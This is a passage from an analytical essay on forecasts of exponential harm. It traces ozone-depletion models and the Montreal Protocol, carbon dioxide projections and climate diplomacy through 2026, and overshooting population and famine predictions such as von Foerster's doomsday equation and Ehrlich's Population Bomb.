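Growth of 3% a year, though far below the 14% of the 1960s, multiplies emissions by about nine over 75 years. The difference between the two scenarios therefore came almost entirely from an assumption about the mid-21st-century market for refrigerators, foam and solvents, which atmospheric scientists had no special ability to forecast.

The global average also hid much larger losses at some latitudes and altitudes. Even with a freeze, the models projected losses of under 1% at the equator, 4% at 40° north (about the latitude of Madrid), and up to 7% at 60° north. Ozone in the upper stratosphere might fall by as much as 25%, against natural variation of about 3%, which would cool that region by about 5°C. The small average loss depended on rising carbon dioxide and methane, which partly offset the effect of chlorine. Albritton thought the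 losses at high latitudes were perhaps the scientists' most telling point, because they implied that a freeze was not enough and emissions had to fall substantially.

Other delegations doubted the American projections, which came from a single simplified model. UNEP therefore brought modellers from Europe and the United States to Würzburg in April 1987 to run identical scenarios through five models. In one scenario, developed countries froze only CFC-11 and CFC-12, a fifth of their use escaped the freeze, and developing countries could increase their use. The models projected an ozone loss of 6.1 to 10.2% by 2050. They projected a loss of less than 2% under a complete worldwide freeze of the main CFCs and halons (related bromine compounds used in fire extinguishers). The projected loss depended most on how many countries and chemicals the treaty covered, and the choice of scenario was the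 largest single uncertainty, according to the report.

The modellers cautioned that their results could agree and still be wrong. All five models handled chemistry and radiation in similar ways, so they could share a mistake, and nobody had adequately checked any of them against the real atmosphere. The modellers also questioned the American growth figures, especially the share of CFCs used in developing countries, which strongly affected the result because that share grew fastest. They recommended that the treaty allow for a prompt response if ozone changed unexpectedly.

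### From Vienna to Montreal

Governments signed the Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer in March 1985. It committed them to research and cooperation and set up a process for further agreements, but it did not limit any chemical. The United States, Canada and the Nordic countries had wanted controls on aerosols, but the European Community, whose members had large CFC producers and had done much less to cut their own use, refused.

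Two months later three British scientists, Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin, published measurements from Halley Bay in Antarctica. Ozone there in September and October, the southern spring, had fallen about 40% below its 1960s level. No model had predicted such a drop. A Japanese scientist, Shigeru Chubachi, had reported unusually low values from another Antarctic station in 1984. Benedick says that the British group at first hesitated to publish because the numbers seemed unbelievable, and that satellite software had rejected similar readings as errors because they were so far outside the range the models predicted.

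The ozone hole, as people soon called it, also showed that damage does not always rise in proportion to its cause. Chlorine over Antarctica had more than tripled from its natural level of 0.6 parts per billion without visibly affecting ozone. Ozone began to collapse once chlorine passed about two parts per billion. Someone watching only the ozone measurements would have seen decades of reassuring data while chlorine rose steadily towards a threshold nobody knew existed.

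Industry's position began to change in September 1986, when the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy, a coalition of about 500 American producers and users, accepted international controls. Formal talks on a protocol opened three months later. DuPont called it prudent to limit worldwide emissions while research continued, and said substitutes could be ready in about five years if regulation created a market for them. In the 1970s it had promised to stop making CFCs if science showed they were hazardous, but in 1986 it was offering only to limit them.

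DuPont's motives are open to dispute. James Maxwell and Forrest Briscoe argue in *There's Money in the Air* (1997) that regulation suited the company because it could expect the rules to create a market for more profitable substitutes. American producers also had reason to prefer a treaty to further national rules that would not apply to their European competitors. DuPont may have had scientific reasons too, but these commercial ones make its change of position weaker evidence that a company heeded a projection at its own expense.

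European governments were the main opponents. British, French and German chemical companies hoped to protect their sales and put off the cost of switching, and their executives sometimes sat on official delegations. During the talks, the Americans came across an official European instruction on the letterhead of Atochem, the French producer. Many developing countries saw little reason to pay to fix the problem. An Indian diplomat told Benedick it was a "rich man's problem" that needed a rich man's solution.

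The American government was divided too. In 1987 opponents of controls within the Reagan administration tried to reverse the American position and remove Benedick as negotiator. They argued, among other things, that people could protect themselves with hats and sunglasses, which brought ridicule from Congress and the press. A cost-benefit study by the President's Council of Economic Advisers had more influence. The council concluded that preventing deaths from skin cancer was worth far more than controls would cost, even on industry's estimates. Reagan then personally confirmed that the United States would seek strong controls.

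In its published analysis, the Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the treaty would bring the United States about $3.6 trillion in benefits at a cost of $21 billion, in 1985 dollars. If the United States had made the same cuts alone, it would still have gained about $1.4 trillion, some 65 times the cost, which is a far better ratio than economists later calculated for cutting carbon dioxide. These estimates assumed that, without action, CFC use would keep growing for decades. With no growth, there would have been much less damage to prevent. But even if the agency had overestimated the benefits tenfold, they would still have exceeded the costs.

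On 16 September 1987, governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which covered five CFCs and three halons. Developed countries were to freeze CFCs at 1986 levels, cut them to 80% of that level in the mid-1990s and reach 50% by about the end of the century. Albritton thought the cut to 80% might only amount to a freeze worldwide, because some countries would stay outside the protocol and others could expand.

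The negotiators allowed for the possibility that their limits were wrong. Article 6 required the parties to review the controls in 1990 and at least every four years after that. Before each review, expert panels would report on the scientific, environmental, technical and economic evidence, and governments could then tighten the limits without negotiating a new treaty. These scheduled reviews were probably as important as the size of the first cuts, because the decision rested on models whose estimates of ozone loss had fallen from 16.5% to 2% within five years.

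### From a 50% cut to a phase-out

While the diplomats settled the final text, scientists flew instruments through the Antarctic ozone hole in a converted spy plane and a DC-8. About two weeks after the signing, they announced that they had found high levels of chlorine and the largest seasonal ozone loss so far. In March 1988 the Ozone Trends Panel, an international group that had re-examined all the earlier measurements, reported that CFCs and halons had caused the hole. It also found that ozone had declined by small but significant amounts between 1969 and 1986 over North America, Europe, the Soviet Union, China and Japan.

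Early that month, DuPont's chairman told senators that the evidence did not call for dramatic cuts. Within days of the panel's report, the company announced that it would stop making CFCs.

The models behind the treaty underestimated ozone loss, partly because they included only reactions between gases. Over Antarctica, reactions on ice clouds convert chlorine into forms that destroy ozone rapidly, and similar reactions take place on sulphate droplets throughout the stratosphere. When Prather and colleagues compared models with satellite measurements for the 1980s, the gas-only models gave a winter loss of 1 to 2% at 60° north, while the satellites measured 6 to 8%. Adding the droplet reactions raised the calculated loss to 3 to 4%, about half the measured loss.

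Scientists now concluded that stabilising chlorine at its current level would make the ozone hole permanent. Concentrations had reached three parts per billion and were still rising. They would have to fall back to about two for the hole to close, and no freeze or 50% cut could achieve that. At the first review, in London in June 1990, the parties agreed to phase out CFCs in developed countries by 2000. They also added carbon tetrachloride and methyl chloroform, two chlorine compounds the original treaty had left out, and created a fund to help developing countries pay for the change.

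UNEP's 1999 synthesis shows that the limits agreed in London in 1990 greatly slowed the projected growth in chlorine but still allowed it to pick up again later. The projections showed a peak only with the further cuts made in Copenhagen in 1992.

Substitutes arrived sooner and cost less than people had predicted, which Benedick attributes to the treaty's fixed dates. The treaty's targets were initially beyond the best available technology, but once companies knew the CFC market would shrink, they could justify spending money on alternatives. AT&T helped develop a solvent from citrus fruit for cleaning circuit boards, and several hundred industry representatives attended a trade fair for substitutes four months after the signing. The chip industry later used roadmaps in a similar way, to tell suppliers when customers would need something that did not yet exist.

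### Did the treaty answer a projection or the ozone hole?

Benedick describes the Montreal Protocol as preventive action based on unproven theories. He says that 30 years of measurements had shown no statistically significant loss of ozone over the middle latitudes, and that the models predicted no global loss from existing emissions for at least another 20 years. Measurements of ultraviolet radiation at the ground showed a decrease.

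Andersen, Rockström and colleagues instead say, in *How the Montreal Protocol Put the Stratospheric Ozone Layer on the Path to Recovery*, that activists, executives, scientists and policymakers created the protocol in response to the Antarctic ozone hole. If they are right, people acted on visible damage and used the earlier projections mainly to understand its cause.

Several facts support Benedick. The American aerosol ban and the Vienna Convention both came before the British paper of May 1985. During the talks, most scientists regarded the hole as an anomaly that might have a natural cause, and they established the link with CFCs only after the signing. Albritton, speaking within months of the events, said that nobody had cited the hole as a reason for the protocol, because scientists had not agreed on what it meant.

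The terms of the treaty also suggest that governments were responding mainly to the models. The models predicted that a freeze would keep the average loss small, but that protecting the higher latitudes would require a substantial reduction. Governments agreed to a freeze followed by a 50% cut. If they had been reacting mainly to a 40% loss over Antarctica that they blamed on CFCs, they would have had reason to ban the chemicals outright, as they agreed to do once the cause was clear.

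But Benedick's claim that nobody had measured a loss needs qualifying, because the negotiators had some disputed evidence of one. Ground stations recorded a fall of about 4% in total ozone during the 1980s, and a satellite instrument recorded a fall of about 13% at high altitudes and latitudes. At Montreal, one group of scientists thought these readings broadly confirmed the theory. Another blamed sensor drift and dust from the 1982 eruption of the El Chichón volcano, and considered six or seven years too short to establish a trend.

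The ozone hole could still have influenced the negotiations, even though it was absent from the official argument. A delegate could set it aside in a technical meeting and still worry about it, and ministers answered to voters who had read about it in the newspapers. The sequence of events also supports Andersen and colleagues. Several governments had argued for international controls before Vienna and failed. Two and a half years after Vienna, many of the same countries agreed to halve production. The ozone hole was new, and the theory had not become much more alarming in that time.

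Andersen and colleagues report that emissions of all ozone-depleting substances were stable from 1975 to 1984 and then rose steeply until 1987. This renewed growth and the ozone hole became apparent at almost the same time, so the dates alone cannot show which one led governments to act. Benedick and Stephen Andersen are not neutral sources either, because Benedick staked his reputation on acting before there was proof, and Andersen worked for the Environmental Protection Agency and on the treaty's expert panels.

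The projections probably put a treaty on the agenda and determined its contents, while the ozone hole probably made reluctant governments more willing to sign. The hole was a focusing event in Birkland's sense, since the public and most policymakers learned of it at the same time. It was a weaker one than an oil spill because its cause was uncertain for almost three years. By the strict test, Americans heeded the warning in the 1970s, most European governments ignored it until after the hole appeared, and the 1987 treaty is a mixed case. The 1990 phase-out was a response to damage that scientists had measured and explained.

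### The world avoided, and the ozone layer in 2026

In *What would have happened to the ozone layer if chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) had not been regulated?* (2009), Paul Newman of NASA and colleagues simulated a world in which production of ozone-depleting substances grew by 3% a year. By 2020 that world had 17% less ozone than in 1980, and by 2065 it had 67% less. In the 2050s, ozone in the lower stratosphere over the tropics collapsed to almost zero, through the same kind of chemistry that causes the Antarctic hole. By 2060, the ultraviolet radiation that causes sunburn had more than doubled in summer at northern middle latitudes.

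The negotiators of 1987 had used the same growth rate but expected an ozone loss of about 10%, because the older models lacked some of the chemistry and the changes in temperature and air circulation. Their projection of emissions was at least as accurate as that of Newman's group, but they badly underestimated how much harm those emissions would do.

The simulation is an extreme no-action projection. It assumes growth of 3% a year, which would make production in 2065 ten times what it was in 1987. The American baseline for the treaty talks was lower, with average growth of 2.5% a year until 2050 and none afterwards. The CFC market had also departed from an exponential trend once before, when consumers became worried in the 1970s. People who saw ozone thinning over their own cities would surely have done something even without a treaty. The 67% figure therefore shows the danger of unchecked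 growth, but it overstates what the Montreal Protocol itself prevented.

The ozone layer is recovering slowly. Concentrations of ozone-depleting substances over Antarctica peaked around 2000 and have since fallen by about a third relative to their level before the hole, according to the World Meteorological Organization's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*. The official 2022 assessment projected that, if current policies continue, ozone will return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over Antarctica, 79 years after the Montreal Protocol was signed.

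The US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration's website for the 2026 edition, *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026), already has the executive summary and lists the full report for release at the end of the year. In November, the news article *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (The Pulse of NH, 2026) reported that researchers estimate the ozone hole will recover in the 2070s, somewhat later than the date given in 2022.

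The ozone hole's size in a single year is weak evidence about this recovery. WMO (2026) ranked the 2025 hole as the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992. NOAA (2026) ranked the 2026 hole as the seventh-largest in 48 years of monitoring. It attributed the size to an unusually strong polar vortex, the ring of wind around Antarctica, which enlarged the area cold enough to form the clouds that activate chlorine. Newman estimated that the same weather would have made the hole one to two million square miles larger if chlorine and bromine had still been at their 2000 levels.

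## Carbon dioxide projections and emissions policy, 1979 to 2026

Like CFCs, carbon dioxide (CO2) accumulates in the atmosphere, and scientists projected the harm from both long before anyone could observe it. But fossil fuels were harder to give up than CFC spray cans because nearly every economy ran on coal, oil and gas. Governments agreed in 1992 to prevent dangerous climate change, but fossil fuel emissions have since risen by about 70%.

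### The Keeling curve and the emissions behind it

The Swedish chemist Svante Arrhenius calculated in 1896 that halving the CO2 in the air could cool Europe by 4 to 5°C, according to a history by the American Institute of Physics. Nobody could reliably tell whether the amount was changing until Charles David Keeling began continuous measurements in 1958 on Mauna Loa, a volcano in Hawaii. He found about 315 parts per million (ppm), and within a few years the rise was clear. Sundquist and Keeling (2009), in *The Mauna Loa Carbon Dioxide Record*, say the record, now known as the Keeling curve, would not have been possible without him. Tans, in *What Can the Mauna Loa CO2 Record Tell Us?*, notes that the annual average never fell in 49 years.

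President Lyndon Johnson's science advisers warned him about rising CO2 in November 1965. They expected the air to hold about 25% more CO2 by 2000, enough to cause marked changes in climate. The actual increase was about 15%. The only remedy they discussed was reflecting more sunlight, for instance by scattering bright particles over the oceans, and they did not suggest burning less fuel.

In 2009 David Hofmann, James Butler and Pieter Tans subtracted the pre-industrial level of 280 ppm from the atmospheric carbon dioxide record and found that the remainder had grown exponentially since about 1800. NOAA (2009) gave the doubling time as 31 years when it announced the study. Hofmann (2009) had put it at about 35 years a few months earlier in *The exponential increase in anthropogenic atmospheric carbon dioxide*, so the figure depends on how one fits the curve.

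Emissions were less regular. The table gives approximate fossil fuel emissions at the main dates in this section. The concentrations are annual averages at Mauna Loa, except the 2026 figure, which is a projected global average.

| Year | Event | Fossil CO2 emissions (billion tonnes) | CO2 in the air (ppm) | Excess over 280 ppm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | | 9 | 317 | 37 |
| 1979 | Charney report | 20 | 337 | 57 |
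| 1988 | Governments found the IPCC | 22 | 352 | 72 |
| 1992 | Climate convention | 23 | 357 | 77 |
| 1997 | Kyoto Protocol | 24 | 364 | 84 |
| 2015 | Paris Agreement | 35 | 401 | 121 |
| 2026 | | 38 | 428 | 148 |

The excess doubled twice in 66 years, or once every 33 years. Emissions doubled in the 18 or so years after 1960 but did not quite double again in the 47 years after 1979. Extending the emissions trend of the 1960s and 1970s would have given a forecast of about 120 billion tonnes for 2026, three times the actual figure.

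The concentration of carbon dioxide can follow a smooth exponential even when emissions do not, because it reflects all past emissions and a change in any one year barely affects it. Land and oceans absorb about half of what people emit, and the rest accumulates in the atmosphere. When emissions growth slowed sharply after the 1973 oil crisis, the excess over the preindustrial level kept growing at its usual rate.

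The excess may no longer be doubling every 31 years. At that rate, it would rise by about 3.3 ppm in 2026, but CSIRO's *Global carbon budget* (2026), a summary by Australia's national science agency of the Global Carbon Project's annual accounts, puts the rise at 2.2 ppm. A single year is weak evidence because weather affects how much carbon dioxide land absorbs, but emissions growth has also slowed for a decade. As with CFCs, the concentration would keep rising even if emissions stayed constant.

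### How the projections fared

In 1979 the White House asked the US National Academy of Sciences to check whether the climate models were credible. Jule Charney, a meteorologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, led a small panel that met for a few days that July. The panel estimated climate sensitivity, or how much the Earth would eventually warm if CO2 doubled. One group's model gave about 2°C and another's about 4°C. The panel allowed half a degree of error at either end, which gave a range of 1.5 to 4.5°C, with 3°C the most probable.

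If S is the sensitivity and C the concentration, the eventual warming from CO2 is approximately

S × log2(C/280)

For the 2026 concentration, the formula gives 1.8°C of warming with Charney's central value, and 0.9°C or 2.8°C at the ends of his range. Because the formula is logarithmic, exponential growth in C would produce linear warming, so temperature records look less alarming than a quantity that visibly doubles.

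The panel also warned that the oceans would delay the warming, perhaps by decades, so a large change could be inevitable before anyone noticed it. Verner Suomi wrote in the foreword that "a wait-and-see policy may mean waiting until it is too late." Later research changed the panel's estimate little. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses the research for governments, still gave a likely range of 1.5 to 4.5°C in 2013 and narrowed it to 2.5 to 4°C only in 2021.

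*Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* (2020), by Hausfather, Drake and colleagues, is the most systematic test of early forecasts. They searched the literature for models that had projected both future temperatures and future CO2, and compared 17 projections, published between 1970 and 2001, with observations up to 2017. They counted a projection as consistent with observations if the 95% confidence interval for the difference included zero. Ten of the 17 were consistent, four had projected too much warming, and three had projected too little.

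This comparison combines two kinds of error, since a model may have the physics right but assume the wrong emissions. To separate them, Hausfather and colleagues also calculated how much each model warmed for a given change in forcing, which is the extra energy, in watts per square metre, that greenhouse gases and other pollutants trap or reflect. They scaled the result to a doubling of CO2:

3.7 × (change in temperature / change in forcing)

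On this measure, 14 of the 17 projections were consistent with observations, so their physics was more reliable than their assumptions about human emissions.

James Hansen of NASA published the most famous of these forecasts in 1988, with three scenarios. He called the middle one perhaps the most plausible, but it projected too much warming. Hausfather and colleagues found that its forcing was too strong, but that the relationship between forcing and warming was about right. Hansen had assumed that emissions of CFCs, which also warm the planet, would keep growing until 2010. His forecast was too high partly because the Montreal Protocol, which governments had signed for other reasons, prevented that growth.

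Some of the successes were lucky. Several models from the 1970s warmed too fast because they assumed that the atmosphere would adjust to extra CO2 at once, but they also left out every other greenhouse gas, and the two errors roughly cancelled out. The test also covers only the global average temperature. It doesn't measure whether anyone correctly predicted damage to harvests or coasts, which a government would need to know to decide how much to spend.

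Oil companies had similar forecasts. *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (Geoffrey Supran, Stefan Rahmstorf and Naomi Oreskes, 2023) collected every known projection that Exxon's scientists made or reported between 1977 and 2003, using 32 internal documents and 72 scientific papers, and tested them in much the same way as Hausfather and colleagues. Between 63 and 83% of the projections were accurate, depending on the comparison. On average they showed warming of 0.20°C per decade, with an uncertainty of 0.04°C, which matched the independent forecasts of the time. Exxon's scientists also expected that researchers would first detect human-caused warming around 2000, give or take five years, and the IPCC reported a "discernible human influence" in 1995.

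ExxonMobil rejects the conclusion that it knew the truth and concealed it. Its scientists published many of their results, and some of the projections in its files came from outside researchers. The study supports the claim that the company's managers had access to sound forecasts more strongly than the claim that their forecasts were better than governments'. Anyone who read the Charney report could have learned much the same.

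### From the first warnings to Paris

Some people accepted the forecasts but did not recommend cuts. In 1983 another National Academy panel, under the physicist William Nierenberg, adopted Charney's range and expected CO2 to double in the second half of the 21st century. It nevertheless advised research and adaptation over any early move away from fossil fuels. The economists on the panel accepted the measurements and, broadly, the extrapolation, but doubted that the harm would be great enough to justify the cost of such a move.

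Climate change became a major political issue in the summer of 1988, when Hansen told the US Senate during a heatwave and drought that warming had begun. The heatwave drew attention to his warning, although a single hot summer was poor evidence of a long-term trend. A few days later, a conference in Toronto called for a 20% cut in CO2 emissions from 1988 levels by 2005. Governments founded the IPCC the same year. No treaty adopted the Toronto target, and emissions in 2005 were about a third higher than in 1988.

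In 1992, governments signed the United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change in Rio de Janeiro. They agreed to prevent "dangerous anthropogenic interference" with the climate, and developed countries aimed to return emissions to 1990 levels by 2000. That aim was not binding, at the insistence of the United States. Scientists had not yet agreed that human-caused warming was detectable, so governments were acting on a projection. But as with the Vienna Convention on ozone, they agreed on a goal and a process without accepting binding limits.

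The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 added limits, but only for developed countries. They were together to cut greenhouse gas emissions to about 5% below 1990 levels on average between 2008 and 2012. Five months earlier, the US Senate had resolved by 95 votes to 0 not to accept a treaty that exempted developing countries or seriously harmed the American economy. President Clinton's administration signed the protocol but never sent it to the Senate, and President Bush rejected it in 2001. The countries that stayed in the protocol met their targets, some by buying credits from others. Much of the reduction came from the collapse of heavy industry in the former Soviet bloc after 1990.

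Fossil fuel emissions grew by about 2% a year in the 18 years after Kyoto, compared with just over 1% a year in the 18 years before it. China, which had no limit under the protocol, accounted for most of the increase as it industrialised. Kyoto may have held emissions down in Europe and Japan, but it did not limit them in the countries where they were growing fastest.

The Paris Agreement of 2015 included nearly every country by letting each choose its own target. The shared goal was to keep warming well below 2°C and try to limit it to 1.5°C. Governments were to submit new pledges every five years. The Montreal Protocol had similar scheduled reviews, but its parties negotiated limits that bound them all. The United States has left the Paris Agreement twice, most recently in January 2026.

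The harm from these delays is easiest to see in the remaining carbon budget, the total CO2 that people can still emit before warming exceeds a given level. If emissions start at E a year and fall by a constant fraction r each year, they add up to about E/r in total. To stay within a budget B, r therefore has to be at least E/B.

CSIRO puts total emissions in 2026, including deforestation, at 43.3 billion tonnes and the remaining budget for 2°C at 1,035 billion tonnes. Staying within that budget therefore requires cutting emissions by about 4.2% a year. After ten more years at the current level, the necessary cut would be 7.2% a year. In 1992, when emissions were lower and the remaining budget was over a trillion tonnes larger, a little over 1% a year would have been enough. The excess CO2 was doubling only about once every 30 years, but waiting for one doubling roughly quadrupled the necessary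 annual cut.

### Why policy lagged behind the forecasts

In *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued that the United States supported the Montreal Protocol on ozone and rejected the Kyoto Protocol largely because of their costs and benefits to Americans. The government had expected Montreal's benefits to be about 170 times its costs. For Kyoto, Sunstein used estimates by the economists William Nordhaus and Joseph Boyer that the treaty would cost the United States $325 billion and bring it $12 billion in benefits.

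The Kyoto figures partly reflect the treaty's design. Its limits expired in 2012 and left out the countries with the fastest growth, so it could not prevent much warming, however harmful each tonne of emissions was. Other ways of cutting emissions could still bring a better return. The *Stern Review*, written by the economist Nicholas Stern for the British government in 2006, reached nearly the opposite conclusion about climate policy as a whole. It estimated that stabilising the climate would cost about 1% of world output a year, while inaction would be equivalent to permanently losing at least 5%, and perhaps 20%, of consumption.

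Much of the disagreement between Stern and Nordhaus is about discounting, which gives future costs and benefits less weight than present ones. Damage of $1 million in 100 years counts as about $250,000 today at a discount rate of 1.4% a year, close to Stern's, but as less than $8,000 at 5%. The right rate depends partly on how much people today owe to later generations, which a climate model cannot determine. Two economists can therefore accept the same temperature forecast and recommend very different policies.

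Discounting cannot fully explain the contrast with ozone, since many of the skin cancers that the Montreal Protocol would prevent were also decades away. Free-riding seems more important. In 2023 the US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that a tonne of CO2 does $190 of harm worldwide. The world would therefore gain from any measure costing less than $190 per tonne avoided, but a country that suffered a tenth of the harm would gain from acting alone only if the measure cost less than $19. With ozone, the United States expected to gain even if it acted alone.

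The Senate's vote before Kyoto fits this explanation well. Its resolution objected to the cost and to exempting some countries, and did not dispute the science. But free-riding can't be the whole explanation, because some countries acted alone. Finland introduced a carbon tax in 1990, and Sweden and Norway followed in 1991, before the climate convention existed. Sweden's tax was part of a wider reform that also cut income taxes, so climate was not the only motive. Still, these three governments come closest to having heeded the warning.

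The cost of substitutes strongly affected all these calculations. In 1990 a government could replace coal power with nuclear or hydroelectric power in some places, at considerable expense, but it had few substitutes to offer drivers, steelmakers or airlines. DuPont had said it could have substitutes for CFCs ready in about five years, but nobody could credibly have promised the same for fossil fuels.

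Companies also worked to make the science seem less certain than it was. Exxon belonged to the Global Climate Coalition, an industry group that lobbied against binding limits and publicly questioned the evidence. In October 1997, two months before the Kyoto conference, Exxon's chief executive, Lee Raymond, told an audience in Beijing that waiting 20 years to act was very unlikely to significantly affect temperatures in the middle of the 21st century.

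We can roughly check Raymond's claim. Every 200 billion tonnes of CO2 adds about 0.1°C to peak warming, according to Mail & Guardian's *UN warns world will exceed 1.5°C global warming target* (2026), a summary of UNEP's latest report. People released roughly 700 billion tonnes between 1997 and 2017, enough to add about 0.35°C. No realistic policy would have prevented all of these emissions, but avoiding even a third would have lowered the peak by more than 0.1°C, and the investments would have kept reducing emissions afterwards.

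Organised campaigns to cast doubt on climate science probably delayed policy in the United States, and American reluctance gave other countries a reason to wait. The campaigns explain less about China, where emissions grew because it was building an industrial economy on coal. They also can't explain why governments that accepted the IPCC's findings still set targets too weak to achieve their own goals. Most of these governments signed the 1992 convention and endorsed the IPCC's summaries line by line, but continued to approve new coal plants and oil fields.

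Gwyn Prins and Steve Rayner argued in *The Wrong Trousers* (2007) that diplomats had mistakenly based Kyoto's design on agreements on ozone, acid rain and nuclear weapons, which were simpler problems. A handful of companies made CFCs, while fossil fuels powered almost everything. Prins and Rayner therefore thought that negotiating targets and timetables would not work until clean energy was cheap, and they wanted governments to spend heavily on research instead.

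They were right that emissions targets would achieve little without affordable substitutes. But research was only part of what made solar power cheap. Germany guaranteed high prices for solar electricity from 2000. The resulting demand helped manufacturers, increasingly in China, expand and cut costs. In that respect the ozone comparison is stronger than its critics suggest, since the Montreal Protocol also created a market for substitutes before they were ready.

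Carbon dioxide is therefore strong evidence that an accurate and widely accepted forecast is not enough to produce timely action. Keeling's measurements were excellent, the warming projections were good, and by 1992 nearly every government had formally accepted the problem. More precise forecasts might have helped a little, particularly by narrowing Charney's threefold range, but they would not have changed who paid for the cuts and who benefited, or given anyone a cheap replacement for coal.

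### Partial success and the emissions of 2026

Policy and cheaper technology have nevertheless slowed the growth of emissions. Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026) reports that greenhouse gas emissions rose by an average of 1.7% a year between 1990 and 2015, and have risen by 0.8% a year since 2016. They reached 58.4 billion tonnes in 2025, counting other gases as the equivalent amount of CO2. Total CO2 emissions, including those from land use, have risen by only 0.3% a year over the last decade. From 2016 to 2025, 40 economies cut their fossil CO2 emissions significantly while growing, compared with 22 in the previous decade. These 40 economies produce about a quarter of the world's fossil CO2.

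Forecasters underestimated some of this progress. Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026), which reproduces UNEP's summary, says that solar and wind power have continuously outpaced even the most optimistic forecasts since the Paris Agreement. Fossil fuel use has also grown more slowly than analysts predicted ten years ago. Once clean power costs less than coal, c in the free-riding calculation becomes negative, and a country gains by switching whatever others do.

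The Global Carbon Project expects fossil fuel emissions to fall by 0.4% in 2026, to 38.2 billion tonnes, with a range from a 1.5% fall to a 0.6% rise. Gulf News' *Fossil fuel emissions fall due to Iran war, renewables* (2026) calls this the first annual drop since the pandemic year of 2020. Pierre Friedlingstein, who leads the project's annual study, attributes about half of the fall to the Iran war and the crisis in the Middle East, according to We Demain's *Émissions de CO₂* (2026). The closure of the Strait of Hormuz raised oil prices and reduced consumption, so emissions may rebound when supplies recover. Total CO2 emissions will still rise, from 42.8 to 43.3 billion tonnes, because of higher emissions from deforestation and peat fires.

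These gains came too late for the more ambitious Paris goal. UNEP concluded in October 2026 that the world can no longer limit warming to 1.5°C without overshoot, which means exceeding that level and trying to return to it later. In the lowest-overshoot scenario it considers possible, warming peaks at 1.7 to 1.8°C around the middle of the century. To follow that scenario, emissions would have to fall by 45% between 2025 and 2035, or nearly 6% a year. Fossil CO2 emissions fell by about that much in 2020, when governments closed large parts of the economy. Countries' current pledges would cut emissions by only 11 to 15% by 2035.

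UNEP expects warming of 2.8°C by 2100 if current policies continue, down from 3.1°C in its 2024 report. About a third of that drop comes from a change of method, according to Inside Climate News' *New UN Report Warns of Lagging Climate Action*. The gap between pledges and policies also seems to have narrowed in 2026, but mainly because UNEP stopped counting the American pledge after the United States withdrew.

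Whether global emissions are about to peak depends heavily on China, which produces 32% of fossil CO2. China's emissions look set to fall by 0.9% in 2026 after two years of slow growth, and India's to rise by 4.4%. Friedlingstein hopes that China has passed its peak but says it is too early to be sure, and We Demain reports that confirming the peak would take five years of data.

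## Exponential forecasts that overshot: population, swine flu and Ebola

The scientists who warned about CFCs and carbon dioxide were broadly right, which is one reason people still cite them. Forecasts of population growth and famine in the 1960s, of swine flu deaths in 2009 and of Ebola cases in 2014 turned out far too high, partly because the forecasters were mistaken and partly because people prevented some of the harm. How much each reason contributed differs greatly from case to case.

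### The doomsday equation

In 1960 Heinz von Foerster, a physicist at the University of Illinois, and his students Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot published an equation in *Science* under which the world's population would become infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026. They had fitted it to 24 estimates of world population covering about 2,000 years:

N = 179 billion / τ^0.99

Here τ is the number of years left until doomsday. Growth in this equation is faster than exponential because the doubling time, about half of τ, shrinks as doomsday approaches, from 33 years in 1960 to 10 years in 2007. Von Foerster's group reasoned that animals compete for food as their numbers grow, but people communicate and cooperate, so a larger population gets better at keeping its members alive.

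They gave the date a margin of error of 5.5 years. That margin measured how well the curve fitted past data, and it depended on the assumption that whatever had driven growth since Roman times would continue to do so.

The paper was partly a provocation. Its doomsday date was von Foerster's birthday, and Time's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D.* (1960) reported that he did not really believe the prediction. He and his students wanted governments to hold the population steady, which they said meant halving the birth rate to just over two children per family.

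The table compares the equation with approximate actual figures.

| Year | Population, equation (billions) | Population, actual (billions) | Yearly growth, equation | Yearly growth, actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1965 | 3.0 | 3.3 | 1.6% | 2.1% |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 | 2.7% | 1.7% |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.2 | 3.7% | 1.4% |
| 2010 | 10.9 | 7.0 | 5.9% | 1.2% |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.9 | 14% | 0.9% |

For three decades there were more people than the equation predicted. A bibliography on Stuart Umpleby's website lists follow-up papers in *Science* titled "Is Doomsday on Target?" (1975) and "Still Ahead of Schedule" (1987). During the 1970s and 1980s the equation did better than many demographers' projections, according to IBTimes UK's *Another Doomsday?* (2026), and the population fell behind it only around 1993.

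But the growth rate had peaked at about 2.3% in 1963, according to IBTimes UK's *End of the World Today?* (2026). The theory required that rate to keep rising, so it failed within a few years of publication, although the total population continued to match the forecast for another 30 years. Anyone checking the forecast against the total would have grown more confident in it long after the growth rate had started to fall.

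The forecast overshot because parents chose to have fewer children once most children survived. Falling child mortality had driven the earlier population growth. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen, quoted in Vesti.bg's *Проучване от 1960 г* (2026), said the doomsday forecasters were right about the past and wrong about the future. The global birth rate is now slightly under half its 1960 level, which is the cut von Foerster's group had called for. Most countries reached it without the kind of population control the group had in mind.

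### Ehrlich's famines

In *The Population Bomb* (1968), the biologist Paul Ehrlich predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s despite any emergency programmes, and that the world's death rate would rise substantially. Famines killed a few million people that decade, in Bangladesh, Ethiopia, Cambodia and elsewhere, but the world's death rate fell.

His population figures were not far off. He gave a doubling time of about 35 years, and the population of 1968 took a little over 40 to double. But he was wrong about the harm that would follow.

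New crops prevented some of that harm. With high-yielding varieties, India raised its wheat harvest from about 12 million tonnes in 1965 to 20 million in 1970. The economists Robert Evenson and Douglas Gollin estimated in 2003 that without the new crop varieties, people in developing countries would have had 13 to 14% fewer calories by 2000. That would have meant much more hunger, though probably not a famine on the scale Ehrlich predicted.

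Ehrlich's warning can't be credited with preventing the famines he predicted. Plant breeders had been developing the new wheat since the 1940s, partly because their funders worried about feeding growing populations, and India imported 18,000 tonnes of the seed two years before his book came out. He had also said that no crash programme could prevent the famines, so the success of one counts against his forecast.

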